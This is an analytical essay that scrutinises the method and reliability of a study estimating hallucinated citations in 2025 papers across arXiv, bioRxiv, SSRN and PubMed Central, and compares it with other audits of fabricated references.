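Kobak and colleagues set the expected level by drawing a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 figures and extending it to 2024. A later study of full papers in PubMed Central, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), fitted the line to data from 2018 to 2022. Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that the level would have stayed where it was in November 2022.

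Because the baseline is flat, the estimate includes any slow drift that began before ChatGPT. If the unmatched share had been rising by 0.01 percentage points a year, the drift would account for about 0.03 points by August 2025. That is small next to arXiv's excess of 0.39%, but about an eighth of bioRxiv's 0.21%. Zhao and colleagues describe the earlier level as "relatively stable". If they are right, using a flat baseline makes little difference.

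The baseline also contains some fake references, such as the one that Tay traced to papers older than ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues subtract these along with the search errors. Their total is therefore an estimate of the additional fakes since ChatGPT, and the full number of nonexistent references in 2025 papers should be somewhat higher.

### The regression

Subtracting the November 2022 unmatched share from a later month's share could mislead if researchers changed what they cite. Suppose the search fails on 0.1% of references to large journals and 5% of references to small regional ones. If small journals grow from 2% to 4% of all references, the overall unmatched share rises from about 0.20% to 0.30%, even with no fake references. That error of about 0.1 percentage points would be nearly half of bioRxiv's excess.

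Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a regression to the individual references in each repository:

Uᵢᵥₜ = α + Σ εₜ · 1{T = t} + γᵥ + ηᵢᵥₜ

- U is 1 if reference *i*, which names venue *v* and appears in a paper from month *t*, is unmatched, and 0 if it is matched.
- α is a constant, the starting level.
- 1{T = t} is 1 for references from month *t* and 0 for all others, so each month gets its own ε. The sum leaves out November 2022, the month with which the researchers compare the rest.
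- γ is the venue's fixed effect, a separate adjustment for each journal or conference that the references name.
- η is whatever the other terms do not explain.

For each month, the study estimates ε, the change since November 2022 in the chance that a reference is unmatched, with the mix of cited venues held constant. An ε of 0.0039 for August 2025 means the search failed on 39 more references in every 10,000 than it would have in November 2022.

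The fixed effects account for how often each journal's titles normally fail to match. A regional journal whose titles often fail has a high γ in every year, so references to it raise ε only if they fail more often than they used to. In the example above, neither group of journals has become harder to find, so ε stays at zero.

As a side effect, the estimate misses some fakes. If a model invents both an article and its journal, and no other reference names that journal, the journal's fixed effect is based on that one unmatched reference, so it explains the reference completely and leaves nothing for ε. An invented article in a real journal does raise ε, because most other references to the journal match. This lowers the estimate, though perhaps only modestly, because models usually name real journals.

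### Rarely cited venues in PubMed Central

For PubMed Central, the researchers excluded references to any venue that appeared fewer than 10 times before 2023. They added this filter to deal with unmatched references to real articles in journals that do not publish in English.

That threshold is low if the researchers counted within the PubMed Central sample, because a journal had to appear in only ten of its roughly 10 million references from 2020 to 2022. The threshold would exclude the article in the small Indonesian nursing journal if too few references cited that journal. It would also exclude references to journals founded since 2023 and nearly all references to invented journals, because few authors could have cited those before language models generated them. The invented article on single-session interventions would stay in because the model attributed it to the *Annual Review of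 Clinical Psychology*, which authors cite often.

The filter therefore removes some fake references along with real ones. This seems a reasonable trade-off, because without the filter, a yearly rise in citations of foreign-language research could be mistaken for a rise in invented references.

### Rates and counts in August 2025

Zhao and colleagues turned the rate into a number of references with a short formula:

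N = R × ε

R is the number of references in a month, ε is the excess rate and N is the estimated number of hallucinated citations. If a repository gained 100,000 references in a month and the excess rate was 0.4%, the estimate would be 400.

The researchers report both the rate and the count for one month, August 2025. The last two columns of the table are not in the paper. One is the count divided by the rate, which gives the total number of references implied by the published figures for that month. The other is the average number of references the researchers collected per month over the 68 months from January 2020 to August 2025.

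| Repository | Excess rate | Estimated hallucinated citations | Implied references in August 2025 | Average references collected per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 | 649,000 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 228,000 | 312,000 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 | 394,000 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3.0 million | 283,000 (10% sample) |
| Total | | 12,738 | | |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of nonexistent citations but contributes only 6% of the total. PubMed Central has a lower rate than arXiv but contributes more than twice as many nonexistent citations because it has many more references.

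These four percentages are for one month, but *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives them as the rates "for 2025". The rates were rising, so they were lower in January and, if the rise continued, higher in December.

The steepest part of the rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Researchers were using language models to write well before that. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 19% of PubMed Central papers from 2023 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, and 52% of those from 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects newer tools that search the web and produce citations, though the monthly rates alone cannot confirm this. Their explanation fits chatbots with web search, which still invented many references in 2025, better than the specialised academic tools that Tay tested, which invented hardly any.

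### Working backwards from the counts

The implied number of references for arXiv is above its monthly average, as expected for a growing repository near the end of the period. For bioRxiv, it is about a quarter below the monthly average, possibly because untitled and non-academic references were removed. The other two figures need a closer look.

PubMed Central's count implies about 3 million references in August 2025, a little over ten times the researchers' sample average of 283,000 a month, so they must have applied the sample's rate to the full set of eligible articles. The excess in the sample itself would have been about 814 references, and the other 7,300 or so are in articles the researchers did not examine. PubMed Central makes up 64% of the August total, and that share is scaled up from a 10% sample.

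A random sample is a sound basis for scaling up. If fake citations were scattered independently, chance would usually change an excess of 814 by less than 10% in either direction. The true margin is wider because some papers contain several fakes. Systematic errors matter more, since scaling up multiplies them by ten. If 100 of the 814 were real works that the baseline failed to cover, the August total would be 1,000 too high.

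SSRN's figures are harder to explain. The count implies only about 40,000 references for the month, roughly a tenth of what the researchers collected from SSRN in an average month. Missing titles may explain part of the gap, because references without one could not be searched for, but they cannot explain all of it if August was a typical month. Untitled references made up 18.2% of the dataset, or about 20.3 million. Even if all of them came from SSRN, the repository would still have about 96,000 titled references a month, more than twice the implied number.

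Some of the rest may have been non-academic, or Crossref may have had fewer references for the newest manuscripts. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives the reason. If the published SSRN count is wrong, it is probably too low. With 96,000 references, the same rate would give about 1,800 hallucinated citations in August instead of 767.

### Projecting the rest of the year

The arXiv and bioRxiv data end in August 2025, so the researchers had to estimate the final months of the year. They fitted a curve to each repository's monthly counts:

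N = c + a × e^(bt)

Here *t* is time in months, *c* is a constant level, *a* sets the size of the growing part and *b* sets how fast it grows. The curve is exponential, so the monthly increase grows by a fixed percentage each month. If *b* were 0.1, each month's increase would be about 10.5% larger than the one before. The researchers read the values for September to December off the curves and added them to those for the earlier months, which gave 146,932. They give this total "assuming these trends persisted through year end".

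If no month before August had a higher count than August's 12,738, January to August contributed at most eight times that number, or about 102,000. The projected months then account for at least about 45,000 of the 146,932 citations, or 31%.

The projected months' true share of the total is probably larger, since the counts were rising through the spring and summer, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate it. Steady growth of either 3% or 27% a month would fit both the August count and the annual total. The projected months would supply 37% of the total at 3% growth and 65% at 27%.

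Because the estimate relies on a sample and a projection, the researchers directly observed only a fairly small part of it. In August, about 5,400 of the 12,738 citations were excess unmatched references in papers they had processed, counting only the sampled papers from PubMed Central. If the same proportion held from January on, they observed at most about 43,000 of the 146,932. The rest depends on the sample being representative and the curves being right.

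A monthly count can rise because the excess rate goes up or because researchers post more papers. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent carry out most of the analysis, found that arXiv submissions have grown by about 9% a year for three decades. At that pace, volume adds only about 5% between January and August, so if arXiv's count grew by well above 5%, most of the growth must have come from the rate, unless reference lists also got much longer. Contaldi's model also includes a seasonal pattern in submissions, which the curve used by Zhao and colleagues lacks, so a busy or quiet autumn could make the real counts differ from the projection.

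Extending the curves into 2026 would be unwise because Contaldi found a second break in growth between December 2025 and February 2026, after the release of models that can work on their own for long stretches. Since then, submissions outside computer science have run 17% above trend.

Some outside evidence supports the assumption that the rise continued to the end of 2025. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers from 2025 and in one of every 277 from early 2026. That makes a sharp drop in the autumn unlikely, at least in biomedicine, but it does not show that the growth was exponential. Zhao and colleagues call their total "conservative", but the projection could be too high or too low.

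### The chance that an unmatched reference is invented

The baseline also lets the researchers estimate what part of the unmatched pool is fake. They call this probability *p*:

p = ε / (ε + u)

The baseline *u* is the share of references that went unmatched from July to September 2022. For this calculation, the researchers estimated ε by quarter instead of by month and measured it against the same three months. When ε was negative by chance, they set *p* to zero.

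For arXiv in August 2025, ε was 0.39%. Reading the baseline off the supplement's graph as roughly 0.25% gives

p = 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.25) ≈ 0.61

So about six in ten unmatched arXiv references were probably invented. This estimate is approximate because it uses one month's rate and a value judged by eye. A baseline of 0.2% would give 66%, and a baseline of 0.3% would give 57%.

With 860,000 references in the month, the same shares mean about 5,500 unmatched references, about 3,350 from the excess and 2,150 from the usual failures. Counting them all as fake would overstate the excess by almost two-thirds. The error would be much larger for earlier months. When the excess was only 0.05%, *p* was about 17%, so about five out of six unmatched references belonged to the baseline.

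The researchers give every unmatched reference from the same repository and quarter the same *p*, regardless of whether its DOI works or its listed authors exist. A *p* of 0.61 is therefore a poor guide to any particular reference, and an editor would want to know those details before accusing anyone.

It is useful for describing the fakes as a group, which Zhao and colleagues do with a second regression:

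y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + error

The outcome *y* can be any trait linked to a reference, such as how many papers the citing author had published before. The terms γ and δ allow for differences between fields and over time. For an unmatched reference, *q* is 1 − *p*, the chance that the failure to match has an ordinary cause. For a matched reference, both *p* and *q* are zero. The coefficients β and θ then give the difference in *y* from matched references for hallucinated references and ordinary failures, respectively.

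An invented example shows how the researchers can estimate the average experience of authors who cite hallucinated references without identifying any of those references. Suppose that before ChatGPT, authors whose papers contained unmatched references had published 10 papers on average. In 2025 the average is 7, and the hallucinated share of unmatched references, *p*, is 0.6. If the ordinary failures still come from authors with 10 papers, they contribute 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the average. The hallucinated references must contribute the other 3, so their authors have 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 papers on average. This assumes that the ordinary failures did not change in character after 2022. If they too had started to come from less experienced authors, the calculation would wrongly attribute that change to the hallucinated references.

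The formula for *p* also implies that out of 100 unmatched arXiv references from the summer of 2025, about 60 should turn out not to exist. People can test this prediction by looking up a sample of those references with a search engine.

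## How well the estimate holds up

A small error in the baseline would change the estimate a lot. PubMed Central gained about 3 million references in August 2025. If the search had become 0.05 percentage points more likely to miss a real work since 2022, about 1,500 of the 8,140 citations counted as nonexistent that month would refer to real works. The best way to detect such an error is to look up individual references, and Zhao and colleagues had students look up 400.

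### The hand check

The researchers drew 100 unmatched references at random from each repository, all from the third quarter of 2025. For PubMed Central, they first removed references to rarely cited venues, as they had for the estimate. Five graduate students and three undergraduates then searched the internet for each work and decided whether it existed. They were told not to use tools based on language models, which might have wrongly indicated that an invented work existed.

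The formula for *p* predicts what share of the unmatched references is fake. In all four repositories, the prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval around the share the students found. Zhao and colleagues show the shares only in a graph, on a scale from 40% to 90%.

A sample of 100 gives a wide interval. If the students judged 70 of 100 references to be fake, the researchers' formula (the Wilson score interval) gives a range of about 60% to 78%, and any prediction in that range would count as agreement. Checking 400 references from each repository would have made the interval about half as wide.

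Still, the prediction passed four separate tests, which together are more informative than one such interval. If the prediction were 70% in every repository and the true share were 60%, a single test would miss the error about 38% of the time, but all four would miss it only about 2% of the time. If the true share were 65%, all four would miss it about a third of the time.

Predicting 70% when the truth is 60% would overstate the number of fakes by a sixth. If the students judged correctly, the hand check makes an overstatement that large unlikely in the mid-2025 estimates for all four repositories. The estimate for PubMed Central alone is less certain because only one of the four tests covers it, yet it accounts for 64% of the August total.

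A student's failure to find a work did not prove that it does not exist. A student might miss a real article in a small Indonesian journal, cited under a translated title, as easily as the software does, and both would then wrongly classify it as nonexistent. An invented article attributed to a well-known journal is easier to judge, because a student can look up the volume and check the cited pages. The supplement does not report whether two students checked each reference, how often they disagreed or whether they knew the predicted shares.

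### Reruns with other settings

Zhao and colleagues also reran the estimate with looser rules for accepting a work as real. They raised the allowed difference between titles from 0.1 to 0.15, cut the required number of Google Scholar mentions from three to two, or did both. For a title of about 50 characters, the higher title limit allows about 15 added or missing characters instead of 10.

The rate rose in every repository under all three combinations, so the rise is probably not mainly made up of real titles that fell just outside the original limits. The researchers graph the monthly rate but do not recalculate the annual total, so it is unclear how far 146,932 would fall under the looser rules.

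SSRN has recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, partly through partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*. Because these papers might cite works that the search finds less easily, the researchers also repeated the estimate using only papers whose main topic OpenAlex classifies as social science. The rise reappeared. This rerun does not explain why SSRN's published count implies so few references for August.

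None of the reruns replaced GPT-4o-mini, the model that sorted academic from non-academic references. A different model might classify some references differently. If it did so in the same way for papers from 2022 and 2025, the baseline would offset most of the effect on the estimate.

The reruns also all kept November 2022 as the reference month. Every monthly rate measures change since then, so if the unmatched share happened to be low that month, every later rate would be too high. For arXiv this risk is small. In a month of average size, chance would typically move the unmatched share by no more than about 0.01 percentage points, while the excess in August 2025 was 0.39 points. Chance could move the share somewhat more if unmatched references cluster in a few papers.

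### New works and late indexing

The catalogues had about three years to add the newest works cited in 2022 papers before the researchers ran their search, but the newest works cited in an August 2025 paper might have appeared only weeks earlier. Zhao and colleagues used a Semantic Scholar release of 4 September 2025 and OpenAlex data from 24 November 2025 for their author profiles. If they used the same copies for the title search, some recent works were probably missing from them. New works have also had less time to collect three mentions on Google Scholar.

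Even a few such failures would matter. To take hypothetical but not extreme figures, if 10% of the references in August's arXiv papers were to works less than six months old, and the search missed 1% of those, the unmatched share would rise by 0.1 percentage points, a quarter of arXiv's excess.

The Google Scholar search should reduce the problem, since a work with its own record there needs no mentions. The timing of the rise is also evidence against late indexing as the main explanation. Late indexing should affect the last few months most, but the steep rise began in mid-2024, more than a year before the date of either catalogue.

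The hand check is the best evidence against the late-indexing objection, because it covered the quarter in which late indexing should cause the most error. A student can find a new preprint on its own web page even if the catalogues lack it. In the example above, the true share of fakes among arXiv's unmatched references would be about 45%, compared with a predicted share of about 61%. A check of 100 references would detect a gap that large about nine times in ten.

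Late indexing may still have slightly inflated the estimate for the last months, and the projection would then carry that error forward to December. Searching for the same references again now would show the size of the error, because most real works should be in the catalogues by now.

### Real works with altered titles

The venue fixed effects correct for a shift from large journals to small ones, but not for a change in how authors cite works within a venue. If authors now translate the titles of regional journal articles more often than they did in 2022, more of those references will go unmatched, and the estimate will include the increase as invented citations.

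Language models could cause this kind of change. An author who has a chatbot translate or tidy a bibliography may end up with a title that no database contains, even though the work is real. The baseline cannot remove these errors if they also became common only after ChatGPT. In the *Citing Less Critically* audit, about half of the GPT-5.1 titles that the first search missed were garbled versions of real works.

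People made mistakes in references long before chatbots did. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes Topaz's group as saying that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. The baseline already includes such errors, so only an increase in them would inflate the estimate.

If half of arXiv's excess consisted of real works with altered titles, only about 30% of its unmatched references would be fake, not 61%. The eight students should have noticed a difference that large, unless they counted works with altered titles as nonexistent. The supplement gives no rule for classifying a title that loosely paraphrases a real one. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how the students classified such titles, which outsiders can't know without seeing their decisions.

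### Double counting

When a preprint later appears as a journal article, the total can count the same invented reference twice. According to the supplement, the researchers found 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 2,241 of these (24%) had a published version among the PubMed Central articles whose licences allowed the researchers to use them.

Applying that share to the estimate of 478 nonexistent citations on bioRxiv for August gives about 116 possible duplicates, less than 1% of the month's total across the four repositories. If the same share held for arXiv and SSRN, duplicates would make up about 9% of the total. The real figure should be lower, because PubMed Central covers the life sciences and most arXiv papers are in physics, mathematics and computer science. Some articles also come out in a later year than their preprints, so the 2025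 total counts their citations only once. Authors can also post the same manuscript on two preprint sites, but the study has no figures for that.

Duplicates are errors only when the aim is to count how often authors made the mistake, which requires counting one version. Both versions belong in a count of the misleading entries readers can come across.

### The projected months

The projection is a bigger source of uncertainty. It supplies at least 31% of the total, for which Zhao and colleagues give no interval. A proper interval would have to account for chance errors in the monthly rates, the uncertainty from the 10% sample of PubMed Central and the possibility that the curve is wrong.

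The published figures allow a rough test of how much the estimate depends on continued growth after August. If the monthly counts had stayed at the August level through December, the last four months would have added about 51,000 nonexistent citations. Two growth rates for the months up to August fit the published figures, 3% and 27% a month. The total for the year would then be about 143,000 at the lower rate and about 102,000 at the higher one.

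The slower rate seems closer to the truth for PubMed Central, because the scale on the researchers' graph of the projection stops at 10,000, not far above the August count of 8,140. The scale for arXiv runs to 8,000, more than twice arXiv's August count, so the total may depend more on continued growth there.

The researchers could now replace their projection for late 2025 with measurements by running the same search on papers from those months, which were already public when the preprint appeared in May 2026.

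### Whether language models caused the rise

Even a perfect count of nonexistent works would not show who or what invented them. The fake reference that Tay traced to papers dated 2019 and 2021 looks just like a chatbot's invention, and it names two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, who published on similar topics. Early language models existed by then, but Tay thinks they are unlikely to have produced it.

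Subtracting the baseline removes such older fakes from the estimate, but other changes since 2022 could have contributed to the remaining rise. Topaz told 林 that his own audit establishes that the problem exists but doesn't identify its cause. He named paper mills and changes in journals' indexing rules and peer review as other contributors. Badalova and Mayr similarly read Zhao's study as showing a pattern consistent with language model use, without proving what caused any particular citation.

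The timing of the rise, which researchers often cite as evidence, is less precise than it sounds. In a passage CIDRAP quotes, Topaz's group argues that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with the models would appear in PubMed Central from mid-2024. But with that delay, a paper submitted soon after ChatGPT's release would have appeared by the middle of 2023. The argument works only if most authors started using the models about a year after that release.

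Publication delays can't explain the timing on arXiv either, since preprints appear there within days. According to the supplement, the steep rise began in mid-2024 on arXiv too. A change in how authors used the models, such as a move to newly available chatbots with web search, would explain why nonexistent citations rose in preprints and journal articles at about the same time. A delay of three or four months between the two rises would still fit the supplement's description.

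Language models are the most plausible main cause. Invented references rose in all four repositories, across fields with very different journals, and they are more common in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance. In computing education research, Denny and colleagues could confirm fabricated references only in the most recent papers they examined. Growth in paper mills would not explain a rise among mathematics preprints very well, and mills can use chatbots too. However, attributing the entire excess to language models is still an assumption.

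### Whether the estimate is conservative

Zhao and colleagues call their total conservative, and several of their choices do lower it, including the loose title matching, the filter for rarely cited venues and the exclusion of theses and government reports. The total also leaves out SSRN manuscripts without reference data in Crossref and PubMed Central articles whose licences do not allow reuse.

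Leaving out untitled references, which make up 18.2% of the dataset, may not lower the total. The researchers calculated their counts by multiplying the rate by *R*, which the supplement defines as the total number of references in the month. If *R* includes untitled references, the total already covers them. Otherwise, the total is about 18% too low, assuming authors invented untitled references as often as titled ones.

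The arXiv figures suggest that *R* includes untitled references. The August count implies 860,000 references, a third more than the monthly average of everything the researchers collected from arXiv, including untitled references. Growth in submissions could explain some of that difference, so the figures are not conclusive. If *R* does include untitled references, the total rests on the untested assumption that they are fake as often as titled ones.

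Zhao's total is too low by the standard of Russinovich and colleagues, who also count citations that pair a real title with a substantially wrong author list. They still call their definition conservative because it ignores minor errors.

It is therefore fair to call the study's definition of a fake citation "conservative". The monthly rates up to August 2025 also seem conservative, provided the students did not count many garbled titles as inventions. The annual total is not conservative, because it assumes that exponential growth continued until December. A cautious summary would be that the four repositories gained around 100,000 or more nonexistent citations in 2025, with an estimate of 147,000 if growth continued.

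### Independent checks

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the study or published a critique devoted to its method. The closest thing to an outside assessment is the July 2026 position paper by Badalova and Mayr of GESIS, a German social science institute. They compare the study's method with that of Topaz's audit and say both are limited by incomplete databases, false positives and real works that no database lists. They accept the two studies as evidence of a growing problem, but did not recheck any of the references behind Zhao's estimate.

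A replication would take some work because reference-checking programs flag many correct references. Badalova and Mayr ran five of these programs on 104 references they had verified by hand, and even the one with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 of the 71 correct references as problematic. Running such a program on a few thousand papers and counting the flags would therefore produce a number far above the true one. An outside team would need to measure its own baseline from before ChatGPT or check a large number of references by hand.

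Other publications repeat the number without testing it. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents for research groups, cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 preprints and journal articles, but does not mention that the estimate covers only four repositories. It also groups the study with research on model-generated text, although Zhao's data came from papers that researchers had posted or published.

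The preLights commentary of November 2026 also summarises the estimate without testing it. The "community comment" label on the page is probably part of the site's template rather than a sign that a reader has responded to the study, since the same label appears on *Mice sense Moon and Sun* (Jose, 2026), an unrelated post about mouse activity.

Outsiders could rebuild much of the study from public sources. The supplement includes the matching rules, the regression and the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, and it identifies where the researchers obtained the papers. It does not link to the researchers' code, the list of unmatched references or the students' decisions. Badalova and Mayr, by comparison, have deposited their 104 references in Zenodo, a public data archive. If Zhao's group released the 400 references from the hand check, one person could recheck them in about 67 hours, at ten minutes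 each.

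## How other counts compare

About ten other teams have counted invented references in their own samples. Some report the share of references that are fake, and others report the share of papers with at least one fake. The second figure is usually much larger, because a paper cites dozens of works. If papers list 50 references each and 0.1% of all references are invented, up to 5% of papers contain at least one fake. If each affected paper has five fakes, only 1% of papers are affected.

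### Journal articles

The largest of these counts is the *Lancet* audit of PubMed Central by Topaz's group. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports a sample of 2,471,758 open-access papers from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. The group kept only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, excluding the other 23%. Badalova and Mayr say a DOI was also enough, but Practical Neurology agrees with HealthDay that a PubMed identifier was required.

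For each reference, the group fetched the record for its identifier and compared it with the details in the citation. They used a series of filters to remove mismatches caused by formatting, such as abbreviated titles, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If no database had the title, they classified the reference as fabricated. If the title was real but had the wrong identifier, they classified it as an ordinary error.

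They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch gives 4,406, which appears to be a typo, since CIDRAP, Badalova and Mayr, and Tay's library page all give 4,046. The worst papers had many more fabricated references than average. In one 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, each on the article's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists.

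CIDRAP reports a precision of 91%, so about 9% of the references classified as fabricated were misclassified. The number of fabricated references among the 4,046 is therefore closer to 3,700. The group did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that its method catches.

Naddaf and Quill looked beyond biomedicine. For their *Nature* feature, Grounded AI sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, taking equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Its software gave each publication a risk score, based on the citation errors that two AI models made most often when the company had them write 20,000 synthetic papers. *Nature*'s news team then checked the 100 riskiest publications by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were real, and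 13 publications remained unclear.

The 65 affected publications make up 1.6% of the 4,000 sampled. Applying that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives the feature's estimate of more than 110,000 affected publications. With sampling error alone, the range is about 90,000 to 145,000. The sample adds more uncertainty because it drew equally from five large publishers and so does not represent the whole literature. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the analytics company Digital Science told *Nature* that the true number is almost certainly higher, since smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking. The software also flagged a few hundred more publications as possibly containing fakes, but nobody checked those by hand.

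*Nature*'s 110,000 is a count of publications across all of scholarship, while Zhao's 146,932 is a count of citations in four repositories, so the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence.

### Computing conferences

Most of the other counts come from computer science, where conferences publish peer-reviewed papers. *HalluCitation Matters*, by Sakai and colleagues, covers 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They looked only at references that mentioned ACL venues or arXiv, searched four databases for the titles, and checked by hand every paper that cited a title they could not find. Of these 2,950 papers, 295 contained at least one nonexistent reference. The share of all papers with such a reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

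These are minimum figures, because an invented article in a psychology journal would not have become a candidate. The team also stopped checking a paper after finding one fake, so their data don't show what share of references were fake.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. It found no "mysterious citations" in 2021, but in 2025, 2% to 6% of papers contained them, depending on the conference. According to Naddaf and Quill, the category includes rephrased titles as well as works the team could not find, so some of these references probably point to real papers.

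Two counts from NeurIPS 2025 show how much the definition and method matter. GPTZero examined the conference's 4,841 accepted papers and found fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%), according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a paper on testing citation checkers. Russinovich and colleagues report that roughly one in twenty papers contained at least two likely fakes. This rate is more than four times as high, even though it leaves out papers with only one likely fake.

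Part of the difference comes from Russinovich's wider definition, which includes wrong author lists. False alarms may also contribute. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker, the program that Russinovich's team built, and found that it caught 32 of 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of 71 correct ones. Their test counted any flagged problem, including minor ones that Russinovich's definition leaves out, so his published count should contain a smaller share of false alarms.

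Xu and colleagues have the longest series, covering 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations, and 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged ones. They judged 739 citations in 604 papers to be invalid, meaning the cited work was untraceable or nonexistent.

In Tramèr's 2025 analysis of arXiv papers, 0.025% of references had a real title but the wrong authors. Zhao's much higher arXiv rate excludes such references, so the two figures do not conflict.

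In the table, the two rates per reference for the *Lancet* audit and for Xu's study follow from their published counts.

| Count | Papers and period | What it counts | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Nonexistent titles above the baseline | 0.27% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | Nonexistent titles above the baseline | 0.39% | – |
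| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, end of 2025 | Nonexistent titles with a PubMed identifier | 0.013% | – |
| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, all of 2025 | Nonexistent titles with a PubMed identifier | – | 0.22% |
| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, early 2026 | Nonexistent titles with a PubMed identifier | – | 0.36% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | Works that do not seem to exist | – | At least 1.6% |
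| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | Nonexistent works, or two or more key details wrong | – | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences, 2025 | Works not found, and rephrased titles | – | 2–6% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | Fabricated citations | – | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Nonexistent works, or largely wrong authors | Usually below 1% | About 5%, with two or more |
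| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | Untraceable or nonexistent works | 0.034% | 1.07% (1.61% in 2025) |
| Tramèr | arXiv | Real titles with wrong authors | 0.025% | – |

### The twentyfold gap in PubMed Central

Topaz's *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers. Zhao and colleagues, drawing on the same archive, estimate about twice as many, 8,140, for August 2025 alone.

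CIDRAP gives the audit's rate at the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The group checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 39.3 per paper, so 10,000 papers had about 393,000 checked references:

51.3 ÷ 393,000 ≈ 0.013%

Zhao's rate is 0.27%, about 21 times the audit's. The gap would probably be wider if both figures covered the same month, because the audit's figure comes from later in the year and its rate was rising.

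The number of papers does not explain the difference, since the audit covered about 66,000 a month on average and Zhao's August figures imply about 59,000. Errors in Zhao's estimate could explain only a little of it. Even if half the estimated fakes in PubMed Central were real works with garbled titles, the gap would still be tenfold.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the audit covered only references with a PubMed number, while Zhao's title search needed no identifier. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could include a fake reference only if it carried another work's number. The references most likely to be invented were therefore mostly in the 23% that the group excluded.

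A short calculation shows whether this could be enough. Let *x* be the invented share of the excluded references. For the two studies to agree,

0.77 × 0.013% + 0.23 × *x* = 0.27%

which gives *x* ≈ 1.1%. If a third of the excluded references were to websites and reports, which Zhao and colleagues dropped, the share among the rest would have to be about 1.6%. Neither figure is far-fetched, given that Zhao's estimate for all references on SSRN is 1.9%.

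The two rates are compatible if only about one in 27 invented references had a PubMed identifier, compared with about three-quarters of all references. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article suggests how an invented reference could get one. Journals seldom ask authors for PubMed numbers, the reader writes, so publishers or PubMed Central probably add them with software, which can match an invented reference to a similar real article. The same reader found a 2025 materials science article with at least nine apparently invented references whose DOIs lead nowhere. This is one person's account, but the explanation of how invented references get PubMed numbers is plausible.

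Zhao's group could test the explanation on the 100 PubMed Central references from their hand check. If about 70 of those were fake, only two or three should have a PubMed identifier. If 30 did, the explanation would be wrong.

If the method misses most fabricated references, the audit's finding that 91% of affected papers contain only one or two would also need to be read differently. A paper with seven could easily be recorded as having one.

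*Nature*'s sample, which did not depend on PubMed identifiers, gives some independent evidence that the audit's figure is too low. At least 1.6% of the publications in the sample had an invalid reference, about seven times the audit's 0.22% for 2025. The sample covered all subjects, not just biomedicine, but the audit's figure could be close to correct only if biomedicine had an unusually low rate.

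However, the same sample raises a doubt about Zhao's figure. At a rate of 0.27% and about 51 references per paper, 100 PubMed Central papers would contain about 14 invented references. If affected papers had an average of 1.4 each, as in the audit, about 10% of papers would be affected. *Nature*'s team could have reached 10% only if nearly all of the few hundred unchecked publications contained fakes. Either fakes are concentrated in fewer papers than the audit suggests, or Zhao's rate for PubMed Central is somewhat too high.

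There is a similar gap for computing papers, where the identifier cannot explain it. In 2025, 1.61% of the papers had at least one invalid citation. Using Xu's averages of 39 citations per paper and 1.2 invalid citations per affected paper, that is about 0.05% of references. Zhao's rate for arXiv is about eight times that.

Xu and colleagues studied accepted papers at selective venues, whereas arXiv also holds work that no reviewer has seen. Checking by hand also tends to give low counts, because people treat doubtful references as real and never look at fakes the software missed. These differences could plausibly explain most of the gap. Still, Zhao's estimates are well above the counts in which people confirmed each fake, so those counts do not confirm the figure of 146,932. For biomedicine, the *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum.

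### Criticisms of the *Lancet* audit

Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings "serious" but told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. The group had validated its system on 500 records. In her view, confidence in the result depends less on the headline number than on how the group designed and tested the AI system and corrected its errors, and on whether others could reproduce the work.

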